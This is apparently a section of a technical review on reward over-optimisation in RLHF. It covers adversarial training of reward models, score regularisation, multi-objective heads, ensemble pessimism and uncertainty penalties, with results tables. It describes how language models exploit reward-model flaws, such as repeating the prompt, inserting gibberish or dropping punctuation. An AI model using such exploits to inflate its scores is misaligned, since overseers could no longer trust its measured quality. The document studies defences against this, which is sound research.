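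Automatic labelling is safe only if the answers really are bad. People checked this by comparing 50 pairs of answers for each of three leading reward models. They agreed that the adversary's answer was worse in 100% of pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter model. The flaws differed between models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Most attacks on one model failed on the others, so developers would need to repeat the search for each reward model.

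The retrained reward models mainly made later training more stable. With human preference data, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with conventional reward models. In the controlled experiments, the language model's best quality rose only slightly. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for conventional training.

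A developer with a reliable independent measure of quality could stop conventional training when quality peaks and get nearly the same result with a third of the compute. The method is more valuable if nobody can tell when quality peaks. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained language model worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers resemble one another.

Some of the stability evidence depends on ratings of the training results by Llama 405B, a language model whose reliability as a judge is doubtful. It recognised only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while people recognised 83%. DeepSeek-R1, which also rated the training results, recognised 71%, so its ratings are probably more trustworthy.

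### Keeping scores centred

Bukharin and colleagues change the training data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change the training loss. A typical reward model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers *h*, called the final hidden state, and multiplies it by a list of weights *w*. The score can be written as

*r* = ‖*w*‖ · ‖*h*‖ · cos ψ,

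where ‖·‖ is the length, or norm, of a list and ψ is the angle between the two. If ‖*h*‖ doubles while the angle stays the same, the score doubles too.

The usual pairwise loss, −log σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), never reaches 0, so training keeps widening the gap between two scores even after the model ranks the pair correctly. Widening the gap from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. Hong and colleagues found that ‖*w*‖ stayed close to 1 throughout training, so the gap grew mostly through changes in the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of better and worse answers grew and became more variable. On unfamiliar inputs, hidden-state norms then shifted away from their training range, and the scores could shift with them for reasons unrelated to quality. Hong and colleagues consider this dispersion the main cause of over-optimisation.

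Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · [(1/(2|*B*|)) Σ_i (*r*_{i,w} + *r*_{i,l})]²,

where *B* is a batch of |*B*| answer pairs. The expression in square brackets is the average of all the scores in the batch. If two pairs score (7, 5) and (3, 1), the average is 4 and the penalty is 16λ.

Differentiating the penalty formula gives the same push for every score in the batch, proportional to the batch average. Two pairs that both score (50, −50) average 0 and so incur no penalty. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' claim that the formula penalises extreme scores individually because the push on each score is proportional to that score.

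The penalty can still reduce dispersion indirectly. Its average over random batches is λ(μ² + *V*/|*B*|), where μ and *V* are the mean and variance of the midpoints of each pair's two scores. The penalty therefore discourages giving high scores to both answers to one prompt and low scores to both answers to another. The pairwise loss allows this because it compares scores only within a prompt.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold model, then tested them on familiar prompts and answers, new prompts, answers from four language models absent from the training data, and both new prompts and new language models. For one standard reward model, agreement with the gold ranking fell from about 85% of pairs to 79% when the answers came from new language models. Whatever the mechanism, the penalised models agreed best with the gold model in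 all four tests. A loss that deliberately widened the gaps did worse than the standard one, as the dispersion theory predicts. Removing the effect of score size altogether also did worse, so the norms seem to contain some useful information.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty changed where errors occurred without reducing their total. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test set whose hard pairs differ subtly. The model without a penalty was published by other researchers.

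| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Hong and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile, because earlier research found that accuracy on the hard pairs best predicts how well a reward model works in training, while accuracy on the easy pairs barely predicts it. They chose λ = 0.001 and used the reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Its answers were 39% shorter than those of one trained with the standard reward model. The reported 7% gain in win rate is relative, from 8.41% to 9.02%, and chance could explain a difference that small. The shorter answers are better evidence that the penalty weakened a preference for length.

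### Learning from ratings of several qualities

A pairwise label records which answer people preferred but not why. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. One network processes the prompt and answer into a list of numbers *f*, and two small output layers, or heads, use that list. One head gives a single score for pairwise comparisons, and the other predicts the ratings *a*. The training loss is

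−log σ(*w*ᵀ(*f*_w − *f*_l)) + ‖*Wf* − *a*‖²,

averaged over the pairwise data for the first term and the rated data for the second. The two datasets needn't contain the same prompts.

Training on the ratings can make the model rely less on shortcuts such as length. Length may predict which answers people chose, but it won't predict the correctness rating of a long, wrong answer, so the shared network also has to learn features that do. Zhang and colleagues found that after training, the pairwise head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads, so developers can then ignore the ratings head.

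The test used prompts from a different dataset than the pairwise training. Language models with 2 billion parameters either learned from the reward model's scores or wrote up to 405 answers per prompt for it to choose from. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The jointly trained reward model outperformed all the alternatives in both settings. Two earlier remedies each failed in one setting. With a text-generation objective added to the reward model's training, the gold score fell as the number of candidate answers grew, and with a reward model that separates quality from length, it fell during reinforcement learning.

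Training two reward models separately and averaging their scores was less reliable. In best-of-*n* selection, it did worse than the ordinary pairwise model alone, because the model trained only on ratings was weak. Joint training raised the accuracy of the ratings head on RewardBench from 66.0% to 79.9% with a 7-billion-parameter base and the smaller datasets.

The alternatives failed most clearly with small reward models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on new prompts with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, neither the ordinary model nor the one with the text-generation objective showed clear over-optimisation, though joint training still did better. They also claim that a 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion, but the average scores were 89.0 and 88.8, and the smaller model was trained on 40,000 more pairwise comparisons.

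Zhang and colleagues also prove that an answer's average predicted rating is at least *c* times its pairwise score, minus a constant ε. This bound is informative only when ε is small. The proof assumes that the numbers in *f* are bounded, and both heads are linear, so both scores are bounded too, and an inequality of this form holds for any *c* if ε is large enough. Even a small ε would not rule out exploitation, because the bound concerns predicted ratings, which can be wrong on a new kind of answer.

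### Lowering the score where reward models disagree

Developers can also leave each reward model's training alone and combine several models into an ensemble. A pessimistic score is

mean − λ × standard deviation,

so an answer loses points when the models disagree about it. Suppose three models score answer A at 5, 5 and 2, and all score answer B at 3.5. Answer A has a mean of 4 and a variance of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. With λ = 1, its pessimistic score is 2.59 and answer B wins.

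There are several other rules for combining the scores. Coste and colleagues proposed averaging, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three from its cautious value, −β log 𝔼[exp(−*r*/β)]. As β grows, the cautious value approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards 0, it approaches the lowest score. For values in between, it can be expanded as

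μ − *v*/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, *v* the variance and κ₃ a measure of asymmetry. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance rule. The table applies each rule to the example.

| Rule | Answer A (5, 5, 2) | Answer B (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.59 | 3.5 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 1 | 3.00 | 3.5 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β), β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 3.5 |
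| Full cautious value, β = 0.25 | 2.27 | 3.5 |
| Lowest score | 2.00 | 3.5 |

With β = 0.25, the variance rule gives answer A a score of 0, although no model scored it below 2. The rule can score an answer far too low when a few models disagree sharply. It is also sensitive to scale, because doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A penalty tuned for one set of reward models may therefore be much too strong for another.

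Uncertainty alone doesn't require caution. The same paper shows that one standard Bayesian treatment scores an answer as β log 𝔼[exp(*r*/β)], which raises the score of uncertain answers. For answer A with β = 1, that value is 4.62, above the mean. The cautious version comes from assuming that an adversary can shift the distribution towards low rewards, subject to a penalty. This assumption better describes a language model that training pushes towards the reward model's errors.

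### Errors that the models share

Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between models. Write the score from model *k* as

*r*_k = *v* + *s* + *e*_k,

where *v* is the answer's true value, *s* is an error common to all the models and *e*_k is specific to one. The spread of the scores depends only on the *e*_k. Averaging *K* models with independent errors cuts the variance of the individual part to 1/*K* of its size, but leaves *s* unchanged.

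Models trained on the same comparisons tend to have large shared errors, because they can all learn the same shortcut, such as rewarding length, whatever their random seeds. A long, empty answer that scores 5 on all three models would keep that score under every cautious rule in the table and beat both A and B. A penalty for disagreement may even steer training towards such answers, because it reduces the reward gained from errors that the models don't share.

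Taking the lowest score protects against an enormous error by one model, including the heavy-tailed errors that can make a divergence penalty ineffective, but only if at least one other model doesn't make the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it, and suggested using models pre-trained with different seeds. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) instead trains small add-on modules to differ from one another, which takes far less memory than several full models. Neither approach removes biases in the preference data.

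Disagreement can also be a poor signal of quality for ordinary answers. In a controlled experiment, Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from their adversary. Penalizing disagreement on every answer may therefore add noise to training most of the time and help only when answers become unusual. For this reason, they used disagreement to find training examples instead of subtracting it from the score. Their adversary still misses any bad answer that both reward models rate highly.

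### Penalties from a single reward model

Training with an ensemble also means keeping several reward models in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds uncertainty into the reward model's training and reports that this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.488 to 0.123 on hard RM-Bench pairs.

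Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity with a small second network. It learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, and its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − λ‖*P*(*x*, *y*) − *T*(*x*, *y*)‖²,

where *T* is the reward model's activation and *P* is the prediction. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They then applied the method to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), choosing among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. In the table, each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

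| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty improved the reward model's choices on all three sets, which is good evidence that it can carry over to new tasks. But on the two unfamiliar sets, the best rule was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the most typical answer. The penalty seems to have worked there by limiting the influence of a bad reward model, and typical answers may be right more often. Even with the penalty, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as the number of candidates grew.

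### Known shifts and new ones

A reward model that withstands one kind of unfamiliar input may still fail on another. This concern applies to every remedy in this section, and the papers address it with different kinds of test.

Hong and colleagues tested on unseen prompts and language models, but the new answers still came from ordinary chat models that nobody had optimised against the reward model. Zhang and colleagues came closer to training conditions by optimising answers to prompts from a new dataset. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training also helped with other transformations, but these all came from a fixed list.

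Bukharin and colleagues have the strongest reply, because their adversary looks for errors instead of working from a list. The search stopped finding errors after two rounds, but that doesn't show that none remain. Training a language model against the new reward model is a better test because it searches in a different way, and training stayed stable for longer. However, the adversary and the trained language model both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they may tend to find similar errors. Training a model from another family against the same reward model would be a more convincing test.

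The cautious value in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* protects against a new shift if the distribution of possible rewards widens or moves lower on inputs the reward model can't score reliably. Experiments are needed to find out whether a real reward model produces such a distribution, because the formula doesn't determine this.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that adapts to the language model's internal activations as they change during training. In the paper's experiments, these activations differed markedly between answers that exploited the reward model and answers that didn't. Adapting in this way could help with shifts that appear only late in training, but it also makes the reward model harder to audit, because a test of one version may not apply to the next.

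### Independent tests and model sizes

Ensembles have the most independent support. Several groups have found that they slow over-optimisation without preventing it. Bukharin and colleagues compared adversarial training with two versions of ensembles. Adversarial training matched or beat both in the controlled experiments and was more stable with human preference data. A method by Liu and colleagues also did well in that comparison. It adds training pairs in which the worse answer belongs to a different prompt, which directly addresses graders that fail to detect when a solution answers the wrong question.

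Two other remedies did less well when Zhang and colleagues, who had not proposed them, retested them. The results above for adversarial training, the sum-to-zero penalty and joint training all come from the teams that proposed those methods. The table gives the sizes, in billions of parameters, of the models in those teams' optimisation experiments.

| Method | Reward model | Language model optimised | Measure of true quality |
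|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 8 | 8 | A 70-billion-parameter reward model and two language-model judges |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 3 and 8 | 1.5 | Another reward model, and GPT-4 as judge |
| Joint training | 2 and 7 | 2 | A 7-billion-parameter reward model |

In all three cases, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the measure of true quality was itself a model and could share the reward model's errors. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking answers against known solutions, but they study only selection among finished answers, not training.

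The models were also small by the standards of leading laboratories, and a more capable language model may find errors that a small one can't. Bukharin and colleagues found flaws in reward models with up to 340 billion parameters, but the ones they retrained had only 8 billion.
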